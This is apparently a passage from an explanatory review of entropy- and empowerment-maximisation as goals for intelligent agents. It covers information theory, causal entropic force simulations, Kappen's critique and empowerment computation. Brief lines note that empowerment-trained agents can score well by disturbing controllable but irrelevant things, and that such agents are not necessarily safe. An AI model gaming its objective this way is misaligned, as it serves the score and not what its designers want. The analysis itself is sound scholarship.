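# Entropy maximisation and empowerment as goals for intelligent agents

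## What does it mean to make entropy or empowerment an agent's goal?

Entropy maximisation and empowerment maximisation are two proposals for what an intelligent agent should pursue, or perhaps already pursues, when nobody has given it a task. Under both, a situation is better the more possibilities it leaves open, so together they can be called option-seeking. An entropy-maximising agent moves toward situations from which many different futures could follow, while an empowerment-maximising agent moves toward those in which its own actions make a large difference to what it will later observe. The entropy proposal came out of physics and the empowerment proposal out of research on adaptive systems, and their supporters have applied them to animals, robots and intelligence in general.

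The proposals are meant to replace goals written for one task at a time. An engineer who wants a robot to cross a room and later to stack boxes normally writes a separate scoring rule for each job, then adjusts the rule when the robot finds an unintended way to score well. In the 2005 paper *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire wanted to avoid this case-by-case work and looked to biology for an alternative. Living things have one fairly general mechanism, homeostasis, which keeps quantities such as body temperature and sugar levels within bounds, but evolution still had to settle which quantities matter for each lineage. The researchers sought a rule that would need no such list and would apply to any species, whatever its body and surroundings.

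### Agents, rewards and horizons

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a game-playing program, a robot or an animal. The state is the condition of the agent and its surroundings at one moment, such as the position of every piece on a chessboard. An action is something the agent can do in that state, and a policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The rule may involve chance, such as turning left seven times in ten.

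A reward is a number the agent receives after each step, higher when things go better. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by trial and error, the aim is to find the policy π with the largest expected total

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

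The horizon is how far ahead the agent looks when it scores a state. Some proposals fix it at a set number of steps or seconds, while others set it through the discount factor. A dead-end corridor and a corridor opening onto a large hall may look identical one step ahead and very different ten steps ahead, so the choice of horizon can change which state an option-seeking agent prefers.

Intrinsic motivation is a drive that the agent computes for itself, with no task reward from outside. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines an intrinsic reward as one that depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime. The best-known examples are forms of curiosity. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts empowerment, which rewards an agent for being in control, with novelty, information gain and prediction error, which all reward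 it for meeting something it did not know or expect. An agent that can do a great deal inside its room but understands almost nothing about the world outside has no reason under empowerment to open the door.

### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

The mathematics comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in 1948 to study communication. Its basic quantity is entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x),

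H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since anyone betting on heads will rarely be wrong.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the entropy left in Y once X is known. Suppose someone presses two buttons equally often, and a lamp glows red or green in response. If the left button always gives red and the right always green, button and lamp share 1 bit of information. If a loose wire makes the lamp show the wrong colour one time in ten, they share 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the colour has nothing to do with the button, they share none.

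Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the input can achieve:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

Suppose the person at the panel with sound wiring only ever presses the left button. The lamp is always red, so nobody can learn anything by looking at it, and the mutual information falls to zero. The capacity is still 1 bit, because the wiring hasn't changed. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv point out a causal difference as well in *Empowerment*, their other 2005 paper. Mutual information is symmetric, so X carries as much information about Y as Y does about X, whichever causes the other. Capacity assumes that someone can set X at will. A barometer reading carries information about tomorrow's rain, but moving the needle with a finger doesn't change the weather. Capacity can therefore serve as a measure of control, which mutual information alone cannot.

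### A worked example of empowerment

To get empowerment, treat the agent as the sender of a message, its actions as the message, and its later observations as what arrives. The empowerment of a state s is the capacity of that channel:

𝔈(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

A is the action, or the sequence of n actions when the horizon is n steps, and S′ is what the agent observes afterwards.

Suppose a robot is in a hallway with three doors. Two always lead to the kitchen and one always leads to the garden. The robot's action determines the outcome, so H(S′|A) = 0 and the mutual information equals the entropy of where the robot ends up. If the robot chooses each door with equal probability, it reaches the kitchen two times in three, which gives 0.92 bits. If it instead takes the garden door half the time and splits the other half between the two kitchen doors, it is equally likely to end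 up in either place, which gives 1 bit. This is the maximum for two outcomes, so the robot's empowerment is log₂(2) = 1 bit, even though it has three actions.

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that in any deterministic world with discrete states, an agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes it can reach, so each additional bit means twice as many reachable outcomes. If a hundred actions all produce the same observation, empowerment is log₂(1) = 0 bits. On an open grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stand still can reach five cells in one step and thirteen in two, so extending the horizon from one step to two raises its empowerment from 2.32 bits to 3.70.

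An agent's empowerment depends on which outcomes count as different. Klyubin and his co-authors count outcomes as different only if the agent can sense the difference. Turning a page with the left hand is the same as turning it with the right for an agent that registers only which page is showing, but not for one that also feels its hands move. A designer can also count whole trajectories as outcomes. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) does this, so deterministic empowerment becomes the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories. If the robot in the hallway records which door it used, it has three outcomes and 1.58 bits of empowerment.

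The maximum in the formula describes what the agent could do from a state, not what it will do. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls this maximum "potential empowerment", and uses "effective empowerment" for the mutual information that a particular way of behaving achieves. The robot that picks doors evenly has a potential empowerment of 1 bit and an effective empowerment of 0.92 bits. In the paper's example, a hiker seeking potential empowerment climbs to the summit, where many trails begin, and stays there, while a hiker maximising effective empowerment from the summit walks down, by different trails on different occasions. "Empowerment" without an adjective normally means potential empowerment.

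### Origins in 2005 and 2013

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv arrived at empowerment by noticing the same pattern in several unrelated places. Good players of the board game Othello try to keep many legal moves available. A high-ranking chimpanzee has a wider choice of mates, and a person with money can do more things. A bacterium surrounded by sugar lives longer and so can reach more places. They summarised the pattern as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". The phrase "everything else being equal" limits the rule to an agent that does not otherwise know what to do. Salge and his co-authors give the everyday example that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle in the house.

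In *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) reached a similar idea from physics. They drew on cosmology, theories of systems far from equilibrium, and Go programs that had begun to beat strong human players by keeping many future positions accessible. Their measure, causal path entropy, is the entropy of the distribution over paths a system could follow from its present state up to a time horizon. In simulations, they applied a force that pushed simple mechanical systems toward states with higher causal path entropy, and reported behaviour resembling tool use and cooperation.

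Path entropy covers every path the system might take, whatever causes the variety, while empowerment counts only the variety that the agent's actions can control and its senses can detect. In an online discussion of the paper, *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces*, a commenter from a group that collaborated with Polani wrote that they had studied "an essentially identical concept" for many years. The commenter welcomed the newcomers, and found it understandable, "if not totally acceptable", that outsiders would not know the earlier work. The complaint about credit seems fair, but "essentially identical" is too strong. Salge and colleagues more carefully described the physical principle as a simpler "proto-empowerment" that shares some of the same properties in a less specific form.

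### Four meanings of "entropy"

The word "entropy" has caused much confusion, and at least four quantities share the name. In an online discussion, one reader thought that Wissner-Gross and Freer were really talking about power, another insisted that they were talking about entropy, and a third warned against confusing causal path entropy with entropy in physics. A cart that has to keep a pole balanced upright, one of the systems in the 2013 simulations, is enough to show how the quantities differ.

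Thermodynamic entropy concerns the microscopic arrangements of matter. It is the quantity in the second law of thermodynamics, under which an isolated system drifts toward disorder. When the pole topples and comes to rest, its energy turns into heat and the thermodynamic entropy of the room goes up slightly.

The entropy of future paths, by contrast, is higher when the pole is upright. Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (2013) explains that ordinary entropy measures the arrangements a system can have, while causal path entropy measures those it could have on its way to possible future states. Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) applies this to the pole. While the pole is upright, the cart can still reach all the futures that begin with a balanced pole, including those in which it lets the pole drop.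 Once the pole is down, the cart can no longer reach many of those futures.

A policy's action entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's actions are. A controller that tosses a fair coin at each step to decide whether to push the cart left or right has 1 bit of action entropy per step, and would soon drop the pole. A controller that always makes the same push in the same state has zero action entropy. The robot that chose evenly among three doors had 1.58 bits of action entropy but only 0.92 bits of entropy in its destination, so the two can differ even in a very small world.

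Entropy can also measure uncertainty in an agent's beliefs, but none of the option-seeking proposals rewards this kind of uncertainty. A controller with a fogged camera may have a high-entropy belief about which way the pole is leaning, whatever the pole is doing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use entropy in this sense for an observer who tries to infer a person's goal from their actions. With eight equally likely goals, the observer starts with 3 bits of uncertainty and loses some of it as the person's actions rule goals out.

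None of these goals requires an agent to make a mess. A shattered mirror will not reassemble, so an agent keeps more options by leaving the mirror whole, since it can still have either a mirror or a heap of glass. The video in Wissner-Gross's public talk makes this harder to see, because it glosses entropy as "disorder" and describes software built to maximise its long-term production. But if a designer counts the position of every shard as a separate outcome, a heap of broken glass does offer a great many distinguishable futures. Ji, Lin and colleagues met a version of this problem when they trained agents on empowerment. They restricted the variables that counted, because an agent can otherwise score well by disturbing things that it controls but that do not matter. Even without a specified task, then, someone still has to pick the horizon and decide which differences are worth counting.

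### Three separate claims

Supporters of option-seeking have made three claims for it, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The boldest claim is that option-seeking describes what intelligence is. In the talk transcribed as Amara's *A new equation for intelligence*, Wissner-Gross defined intelligence as a physical process "that tries to maximize future freedom of action", and he told Inside Science that he and his colleagues regarded the work as a grand unified theory of intelligence. The published paper more modestly offers a "potentially general thermodynamic model of adaptive behavior". The science writer Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, had at first defended the work against its critics. After watching a promotional video, he decided that their criticism of the publicity was fair, though he still thought the paper sober and interesting as an exercise in asking how particles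 would behave under a different law. The bold claim requires intelligent behaviour in general to come from option-seeking, including the behaviour of people who commit themselves to one course and shut out the rest, so examples of option-seeking systems doing clever-looking things are not enough to establish it.

One biological claim is that option-seeking explains how organisms behave. Klyubin and colleagues argue that natural selection could hardly tune a creature's response to every situation it might meet, because death is a crude and infrequent signal and populations are often small. An inner sense of having more or less control would fill the gap by guiding the creature at every moment. Salge and colleagues split the idea into two hypotheses. The first is that organisms with no specific goal at hand behave as if they were maximising empowerment, though they need not actually compute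 a channel capacity. The second is that adaptation raises empowerment over the generations by fitting a creature's senses to what its actions can affect. The first hypothesis can be tested, since it predicts that people will tend to prefer situations of high empowerment. Salge and colleagues concede that the work up to 2013 was not conclusive.

The engineering claim is that option-seeking is a good goal to build into a machine. This could be true even if animals don't seek options and intelligence is something else. Salge and colleagues hypothesise that empowerment produces behaviour useful for a range of tasks, but they note that the machine will not go to the state a user wants if that state is not highly empowered. Ji, Levine and colleagues supported part of the hypothesis by proving that, when the number of states is finite and no kind of task is favoured over another, a state's empowerment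 sets a minimum on how well an agent starting there can adapt to a task it learns about later. They also proved that this guarantee fails when states vary continuously, because an agent can then have unlimited empowerment and almost no ability to adapt.

An agent that maximises entropy or empowerment is not necessarily useful or safe. When io9 asked Wissner-Gross, in *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, whether a superintelligence that maximised causal entropy would be friendly, he replied that "we don't yet have a universal answer to that". Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider a machine that maximises a person's empowerment instead of its own, and they decline to call that objective safe by itself. Such an assistant may choose an interface that gives the person wide influence over things irrelevant to any goal they might have, rather than one that would let them achieve all of those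 goals.

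## Can a drive toward diverse futures produce intelligent behaviour?

The best-known evidence that a drive toward diverse futures can produce intelligent behaviour comes from four computer simulations in which Wissner-Gross and Freer applied their causal entropic force in 2013. In each simulation, a few simple objects with no goal or training behaved in ways that looked clever. Critics have since disputed whether the published formula yields that force, and what this behaviour would show if it did.

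### From a rubber band to a causal entropic force

The theory starts from the entropic force in physics. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its long molecules can coil up in many ways but lie straight in very few, so random jostling moves them from straight to coiled. Physicists call each complete arrangement of the molecules a microstate, and a group of arrangements that share some overall feature, such as the length of the band, a macrostate. The force is the temperature times the gradient of the entropy, F = T∇S, where the gradient is the direction and steepness of the entropy's increase.

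Wissner-Gross and Freer defined a microstate as an entire path, meaning everything the system does from now until the horizon, a time τ later, instead of its arrangement at one moment. They then grouped all the paths that begin from the same present state into one macrostate. For example, all the paths that begin with a pole hanging from a cart form one macrostate, and all the paths that begin with the pole balanced upright on the cart form another.

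The entropy of such a macrostate is the causal path entropy:

S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t)

This is Shannon's formula adapted to paths. Pr(x(t)|x(0)) is the probability that the system follows the path x(t), given its present state x(0), averaged over whatever the surroundings might do in the meantime. An integral over all possible paths replaces the sum because paths vary continuously. Boltzmann's constant, k_B, converts the result into units of thermodynamic entropy.

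The causal entropic force then has the same form as the pull of the rubber band:

F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), taken at the present state X₀

T_c is the "causal path temperature", which sets how hard the force pushes. No thermometer would register it.

To simulate the force, the researchers chose certain movable parts of a system, such as the cart under the pole, and let a bath of heat at temperature T_r shake only those parts. At short, regular intervals the bath gives each of them a fresh random push, which comes from a bell curve centred on zero. With f_j(0) standing for the first push on part j, the force on that part works out as

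F_j(X₀, τ) = −(2T_c/T_r) ∫ f_j(0) Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t)

The force applied to the system is an average of the first pushes in many imagined random futures, with each push weighted by the diversity of the long-term paths it opens. This diversity covers every part of the system, so the force on the cart depends partly on what the pole could do.

The force has two free parameters, T_c and τ, and Wissner-Gross and Freer list three cases in which it vanishes. If the laws of motion are the same at every position, no position has more futures than any other, which is why the simulations needed a boundary. If τ shrinks to zero, the paths have no time to diverge. If the system and its surroundings are both deterministic, each state has exactly one future.

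### The four simulations

The simplest simulation put a particle in a two-dimensional box. The force pushed the particle to the centre, the point farthest from the walls, where random motion could carry it along the widest variety of paths. Without the force, the particle's average position would also have drifted toward the centre, but its most likely position would have remained its starting point.

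In the cart-and-pole simulation, the force acted only on the cart, and the pole started out hanging straight down. The cart swung the pole up and kept it balanced, with small wobbles that reminded the researchers of how people sway when standing. An upright pole can fall to any other angle with little energy. A pole spinning continuously would also pass through every angle, but always in the same direction, so its possible future momenta would be less varied.

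The researchers based the tool-use puzzle on experiments with chimpanzees and crows. A large disc represented the animal and was too wide to enter a tube holding a small disc. A second small disc lay outside. With the force acting on it, the large disc knocked the second disc into the tube, where it hit the trapped disc and freed it. The large disc could then bump the freed disc about, which the researchers described as "a sort of 'play'".

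The rope puzzle was based on tests in which pairs of chimpanzees, rooks or elephants have to pull a rope together to bring an object within reach. Two discs sat in separate compartments, each with a lightweight "handle" disc. A string joined the handles and ran around a horizontal bar, which held a target disc that neither of the two discs could reach. The researchers chose the masses and drag so that pulling both ends at once produced a much larger downward force than pulling one end, or pulling the two at different times. They also offset the discs' starting positions, so that a disc that pulled too early would drag the string out of the other's reach. The discs first lined up with each other and then pushed down on the handles together. This lowered the bar, and both discs could then knock the target about.

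Wissner-Gross and Freer say that each disc in the rope puzzle had its own, independent force. In their formula, however, both forces are gradients of the path entropy of the whole system. Each disc therefore moves to increase an entropy that includes the other disc's futures, so the puzzle leaves out the conflict of interest that makes cooperation hard for animals. The discs' timing is still impressive, given that neither has a plan.

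The four systems showed interesting behaviour only when two conditions held. The energy of the forcing, k_B T_c, had to exceed the typical energy of the system's own motion, which for the cart and pole is the energy needed to lift the pole from hanging to upright. The horizon τ also had to exceed the system's typical timescale, such as the time the pole takes to swing through half a circle under gravity. With a shorter horizon, futures that begin from a balanced pole are too far off to affect the force.

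### Does the formula produce the force?

The most damaging objection is mathematical. Kappen (2018), in *Comment*, argued that in systems like these the causal path entropy is the same in every state, so its gradient is zero and there is no force to explain the behaviour.

Suppose a coin toss replaces the heat bath and shoves the cart a fixed amount left or right at each tick. Ten ticks allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences of tosses, each of which sends the cart and pole along a different path. The entropy of these paths is 10 bits whether the pole starts out hanging or upright. Starting upright spreads the paths much further apart, because a small shove can topple the pole either way, but it doesn't change how many there are.

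Kappen's proof covers random pushes that follow a bell curve. When the next state depends only on the present one, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. The entropy of a bell curve depends on its width and has nothing to do with where its centre lies. In one dimension, noise with variance ν contributes

s = ½ ln(2πν) + ½

at each step. Gravity, springs and everything else in the system's mechanics only shift the centre. If ν is the same in every state, N steps have an entropy of N × s from any starting point. The noise in the 2013 simulations was of this kind, since its size depended on the masses and the temperature of the bath and not on where anything was.

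The weighted-average form of the force gives the same result. Each imagined future has a partner whose first push is equally strong but in the opposite direction, and whose later pushes are identical. The bell curve makes the two futures equally probable, so they carry equal weight and their first pushes cancel. The average is therefore zero.

Walls could change this if they absorbed whatever hit them. For example, if a walker that moves by coin toss is one step from a ledge with three tosses left, only three of the eight possible sequences keep it from going over, while a walker in the middle of a wide floor has all eight. Kappen grants that the entropy can then vary from place to place, but the behaviour would come entirely from the walls. Wissner-Gross and Freer give every path outside the allowed region a probability of zero, but that is equally true with reflecting walls, and Kappen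 notes that the simulated walls were elastic. A path that bounces off such a wall is the mirror image of one that would have gone straight through, so the wall removes no futures.

The mirror-image argument depends on whether paths include momentum as well as position. A gentle push away from a wall and a hard push into it can bring a ball to the same spot at the same moment, but at different speeds. Wissner-Gross and Freer's paths include momentum, so these two futures remain distinct and Kappen is right. If the paths recorded only position, the two futures would merge, and places near the wall would have fewer distinct futures than the centre of the box.

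Weighting the paths differently doesn't help much either. Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, restated the principle so that all available future paths are equally probable, and a system moves to a new state with a probability proportional to the number of paths that the state opens. A state with fewer available moves scores lower under this rule, but in the coin-driven cart every state has the same two moves, so every state still opens the same number of paths. Where boundaries remove moves, as for a particle in a box, the rule does have an effect, and that effect has a precedent. A reader who commented on Ball's first account of the work pointed to the maximal entropy random walk, in which a particle confined to a line segment is most likely to be near the middle, whereas ordinary diffusion would spread it evenly.

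Kappen also considers continuous time instead of discrete steps. As the steps shrink, the path entropy diverges and has no well-defined gradient. A related quantity, relative entropy, remains well defined in this limit and can vary from state to state. It measures how far one distribution over paths departs from another, so it requires a reference motion, and Wissner-Gross and Freer specify none. Kappen allows that the argument might fail if the paths omitted some of the system's degrees of freedom. He suggests this might explain the tool and rope puzzles, but not the particle or the pole. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2013 paper, in which path diversity covers all the degrees of freedom.

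Searches found no reply by Wissner-Gross and Freer and no defence by anyone else. The simulated objects presumably did move as reported, so something in the program must have pushed them, possibly the way it estimated entropy. Wissner-Gross and Freer mention estimating the force from randomly sampled futures, and such an estimate generally has to treat nearby paths as alike. The 1,024 paths from a hanging pole would then fall into a few groups and those from an upright pole into many, so the upright pole would have a higher estimated entropy. If this is what happened, the behaviour came from a coarser entropy than the one the paper defines, and it would depend on how coarse the grouping was.

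Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702*, complained about priority instead, and compared the force equations with similar ones from his earlier model of particles that form an elastic body.

### What the simulations show about intelligence

Even if its mathematics were repaired, the force would still be something the researchers had added. Ball wrote in his first account that they "just imposed that property" and that the particles had no real reason to obey it. Wissner-Gross told Inside Science that the paper was an attempt to describe intelligence "as a fundamentally thermodynamic process", but the second law of thermodynamics does not explain why particles would obey this force. A gas spreads through a room because spread-out arrangements vastly outnumber the others. A commenter in the online discussion *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces* pointed out that this drift is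 quite different from seeking out a high-entropy situation to solve a problem. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that evolution could explain such behaviour, since creatures that acted as if under such a force would be ready for change and might survive better. None of the four simulations includes evolution, so this is a conjecture.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, attacked the paper in the New Yorker in 2013. They complained, as Ball reports, that its physics was "made up". They also objected that intelligent creatures often give up options on purpose. Ball thought the complaint about physics unfair. Physicists, especially in cosmology and string theory, often ask what would happen if a system obeyed a different rule, and they learn from the answers which features of a phenomenon are essential. The rule also had precedents in physics. In quantum electrodynamics,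 physicists already calculate how light travels by adding up all its possible paths, and some physicists had proposed that systems out of equilibrium produce entropy as fast as they can.

Ball's defence justifies the paper as physics but supports it less as an account of minds, because a rule can be worth exploring even if no animal follows it. Ball quotes Davis attributing the disagreement to a difference between disciplines. A physicist may admire one short equation that produces something like elementary intelligence, whereas Davis and Marcus cared about "explanatory or computational power" and hardly at all about parsimony. Kappen's objection also matters for Ball's defence, because a "what if" calculation is informative only when the behaviour follows from the stated rule.

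The commenter who contrasted entropy's drift with deliberate seeking also objected that anyone can run a simulation, see where the discs end up, and only then name them "hand", "tool" and "food" to fit the result. This isn't quite fair to the tool-use puzzle, which the researchers modelled on published animal tests. But the commenter is right that much of the intelligence lies in choosing which quantity to maximise. A hungry crow uses a stick because there is food in the tube, whereas the large disc would have done the same for a pebble, and there would have been no reason for it to stop once the object was out.

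The force on the disc also relied on knowledge that a crow has to acquire. The probabilities in the formula come from the true laws of motion, so the force reflects exactly how every collision would turn out. A real animal must find out that sticks are rigid and that a particular stick fits the hole, and some of its predictions will be wrong. Wissner-Gross and Freer acknowledge this when they suggest that real agents would sample futures from a learned model. Some other mechanism would then have to do the learning, which is a large part of what people mean by intelligence.

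Scale is also a difficulty, because three discs in a box have far fewer possible futures than a kitchen or a conversation. An agent with ten choices at each step faces 10²⁰ sequences of actions when it looks twenty steps ahead, so it must know which futures are worth sampling, and the formula does not specify which. One commenter was reminded of a program that plays Nintendo games by choosing whatever action most increases certain values in the console's memory over the next moments. That program does very well at some games but is not a promising route to a player as general as a person. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who evolves simulated robots, told Inside Science that he wanted to better understand how the researchers were getting their "impressive results".

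The publicity went well beyond toy problems. Wissner-Gross had founded a company to explore uses in robotics, economics and defence, and the researchers called their software Entropica. A promotional video claimed that Entropica could "earn money trading stocks, without being told to do so", and showed it commanding a fleet of ships. Ball asked whether the software had made real money or had only done reasonably well in a simple market simulation, and how the tool-use result could possibly be useful in agriculture, as the video promised. He also disliked the video's cuts between discs and real animals, which implied that the model explained the animals. He thought an investor would notice that the video gave no indication of how Entropica worked.

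### Successors to the 2013 theory

Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester (2018), in *Fractal AI*, turned the idea into a planning algorithm. The program makes many copies of the present situation, which they call walkers, and sends each one off with a random first action followed by more random actions. At every tick each walker receives the score

V = R^α × D

where R is the reward at its current position and D is its distance from another walker picked at random. A walker with a low score is likely to jump to the position of a higher-scoring one, and it takes over that walker's first action as well. Suppose six walkers start out evenly divided between actions A and B, and by the horizon five of them carry the label B. The agent then chooses B with a probability of five in six.

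The factor D keeps the walkers spread over many different futures, and the exponent α sets how much the reward counts. This design avoids Kappen's objection because it uses how widely the end points are scattered, not the entropy of whole paths. Every state has 1,024 possible toss sequences, but their end points can be close together or far apart depending on the state.

Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester report that the algorithm matched or beat the best earlier planning programs on all 50 Atari games they tried, but their table of scores shows it behind on one, Wizard of Wor, with 99,900 points against 161,640. It beat a professional human games tester on 49 of the games and needed, on average, 359 times fewer simulated steps per action than the rival planners. These are strong results for planning, but they provide little evidence of what a drive toward diverse futures can do on its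 own. One version of the program searched until some path reached a target score. In another experiment, a simulated rocket caught rocks with a hook on an elastic band, and its reward combined the rocket's health with the hook's progress toward its target. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester call the comparison with learning programs "apples-to-bananas". The Atari program could try out moves on copies of the game itself, a perfect simulator that learning programs do not have.

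Setting α to zero removes the reward and leaves only the preference for spread. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester call this mode "common sense" and compare it to an autopilot that can keep a plane out of danger almost indefinitely. This is useful, but it doesn't give the agent a goal. Their framework normally also includes a basic reward that is zero in any state where the agent is "dead", so a designer still has to decide which states count as dead.

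Others carried the idea into models of flocking, such as *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (2023), and into the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards an agent directly for varied actions and states. The closest recent relative of the cart and pole comes from Shah and Tiomkin (2026), in *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*. They cite the 2013 paper as one of two sources for the idea that intelligent behaviour in nature often occurs at the "edge of chaos", where a system is unstable but still manageable. Their agent seeks states in which a tiny disturbance would grow quickly if nobody corrected it, provided that feedback can keep it in check. The measure is a sum of Lyapunov exponents, the rates at which nearly identical starting points move apart:

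CIP = Σ λᵢ, over all λᵢ > 0

When a weight is balanced on top of a light one-metre pole with a fixed pivot, a very slight lean grows about 23-fold in a second. A hanging pole only swings back and forth, so its score is zero.

This quantity varies from state to state even when the noise does not, because it depends on how strongly the system amplifies a disturbance. It therefore captures what seemed special about the upright pole without using the 2013 entropy. With no other reward, a simulated humanoid learned to get up from the floor and stay standing. Shah and Tiomkin report that earlier forms of intrinsic motivation failed at this task and did worse on standard robot-learning benchmarks. The comparison somewhat favours their method, since they chose tests of physical usefulness and, as they say, the rival methods aim at other things, such as novelty or diversity. The agent also plans by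 sampling futures from a model of its body's dynamics, so it has the same advantage as the discs. Still, getting a humanoid off the floor is a much harder control problem than balancing a pole, so the result partly answers the complaint about toy problems.

Several theories published in 2026 also try to explain intelligence through physics, but they measure other quantities. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) measure how many bits of structure an agent learns per joule of energy and, separately, its empowerment per joule. They warn that the results depend on the chosen benchmark. In *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, Fagan (2026) defines intelligence as the goal-directed work a system does per unit of information it irreversibly processes. A separate mathematical term represents the goal and picks out the part of the system's effect on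 the world that serves it. Someone has to specify the objective in Fagan's equations, whereas Wissner-Gross had told Inside Science that his software "self-determines what its own objective is".

Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, argues that physical theories of intelligence need an explicit test of usefulness, because crystals, flames and hurricanes also build and maintain order. In one of his examples, three agents must choose an action that depends on a hidden bit, which comes with a second, irrelevant bit. One agent stores the relevant bit, another stores both, and the third stores only the irrelevant one. The third agent holds as much information as the first and spent as much energy acquiring it, but it chooses correctly only half the time. Djordjevic concedes that the standard of usefulness is "not something derived from physics alone". For an organism it may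 be survival, and for a machine it may be whatever its users want.

LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, make a similar point about control. For a simple regulation task, they built controllers that pass on the same amount of information but have opposite effects. A thermostat wired backwards, which heats a hot room and cools a cold one, responds to the temperature just as reliably as one that works. They mention the causal-entropic research only briefly, as work on how access to future states can generate "apparently adaptive behaviour".

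## How is empowerment calculated, and what do agents that maximise it do?

An agent that maximises empowerment scores each state it could move to next, and that score is a channel capacity. In a small grid world, a program can calculate the score by counting the cells the agent can reach. The exact calculation is infeasible for a robot or a web browser, so researchers have spent much of their effort since 2005 on approximating it. Agents that follow these scores balance poles and ride simulated bicycles, but their behaviour depends heavily on settings the designer chooses.

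### Varied outcomes that the agent can predict

The mutual information in the definition of empowerment is a difference between two entropies. For a sequence A of n actions and the later observation S′, the definition becomes

𝔈ₙ(s) = max over p(A) of [ H(S′|s) − H(S′|A, s) ]

The first term measures how varied the later observations are. The second measures how uncertain they remain given the agent's actions. A high score therefore requires varied outcomes that the agent can bring about at will.

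Empowerment is above zero only if outcomes vary and the agent's actions help predict them. If a fruit machine shows one of eight symbols at random, whichever lever the player pulls, the outcome has 3 bits of entropy. Knowing the lever leaves all 3 bits of uncertainty, so empowerment is 3 − 3 = 0. In a car with a flat battery, every press of the accelerator has the same result, so the entropy and the remaining uncertainty are both zero, and so is empowerment.

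Most real cases fall in between. Suppose a robot on an icy floor can step left or right, and the ice reverses the step one time in ten, so the numbers are the same as for the lamp with the loose wire. The robot's best mix is to choose each direction half the time. The first term is then 1 bit and the second is 0.469 bits, so its empowerment is 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53 bits.

If the ice reversed half the steps, the robot's empowerment would be zero. If the ice reversed every step, empowerment would return to 1 bit, because the robot could reach either side by stepping the other way. Empowerment doesn't measure whether an action has the intended effect, so a thermostat wired backwards has the same empowerment as a working one.

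### Finding the best mix of actions

The maximum in the formula ranges over every way of mixing the available actions. The usual way to find it is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, from 1972, which repeatedly reweights the actions. The program starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. It then works out how much the outcomes of each sequence stand out from the average outcome of the current mix:

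d(a) = Σ p(s′|a) log₂ [ p(s′|a) / p(s′) ], summed over the outcomes s′

The program multiplies the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power d(a), rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and repeats these steps until its estimate of the capacity stops changing.

In the hallway example, two doors lead to the kitchen and one to the garden. When the robot chooses evenly among the three doors, it reaches the kitchen two times in three. The formula then multiplies the probability of each kitchen door by 1.5 and that of the garden door by 3. After rescaling, each kitchen door has a probability of a quarter and the garden door has a half. This is already the best mix after one round, but noisy worlds take more rounds.

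Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe a more lopsided case, in which an agent has 100 actions, 99 of which lead to the same state. If the agent chooses uniformly at random, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, as if it had almost no choice. Reweighting the actions so that the odd one has half the probability raises the mutual information to the full 1 bit.

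The agent uses this mix only to calculate empowerment. To choose an action, it scores the states one step away and takes the action that leads to the highest score, or to the highest average score when the outcome is uncertain.

The number of action sequences grows quickly with their length, which makes empowerment hard to compute. An agent with five actions has 125 sequences of three steps, 3,125 of five steps and nearly ten million of ten steps. In Jung and colleagues' method, the computation in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences. They looked further ahead by holding each action for several simulation steps. Salge and colleagues describe another shortcut, in which the program keeps only the sequences that contribute most to empowerment and extends them from the points where they end.

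Adding up one-step empowerment scores can miss control that an agent has only over a longer horizon. In an example from Belikov, an agent enters 0 or 1 twice, then sees a 1 if its two entries differed and a 0 if they matched. The agent controls 1 bit through the two entries together, but nothing through either one alone.

### Approximations for larger problems

Angles and speeds vary continuously, so without noise the exact definition would give every state infinite empowerment. A motor setting with unlimited decimal places, read back by a perfect sensor, could carry unlimited information. Empowerment is finite only if some noise makes nearby outcomes hard to tell apart.

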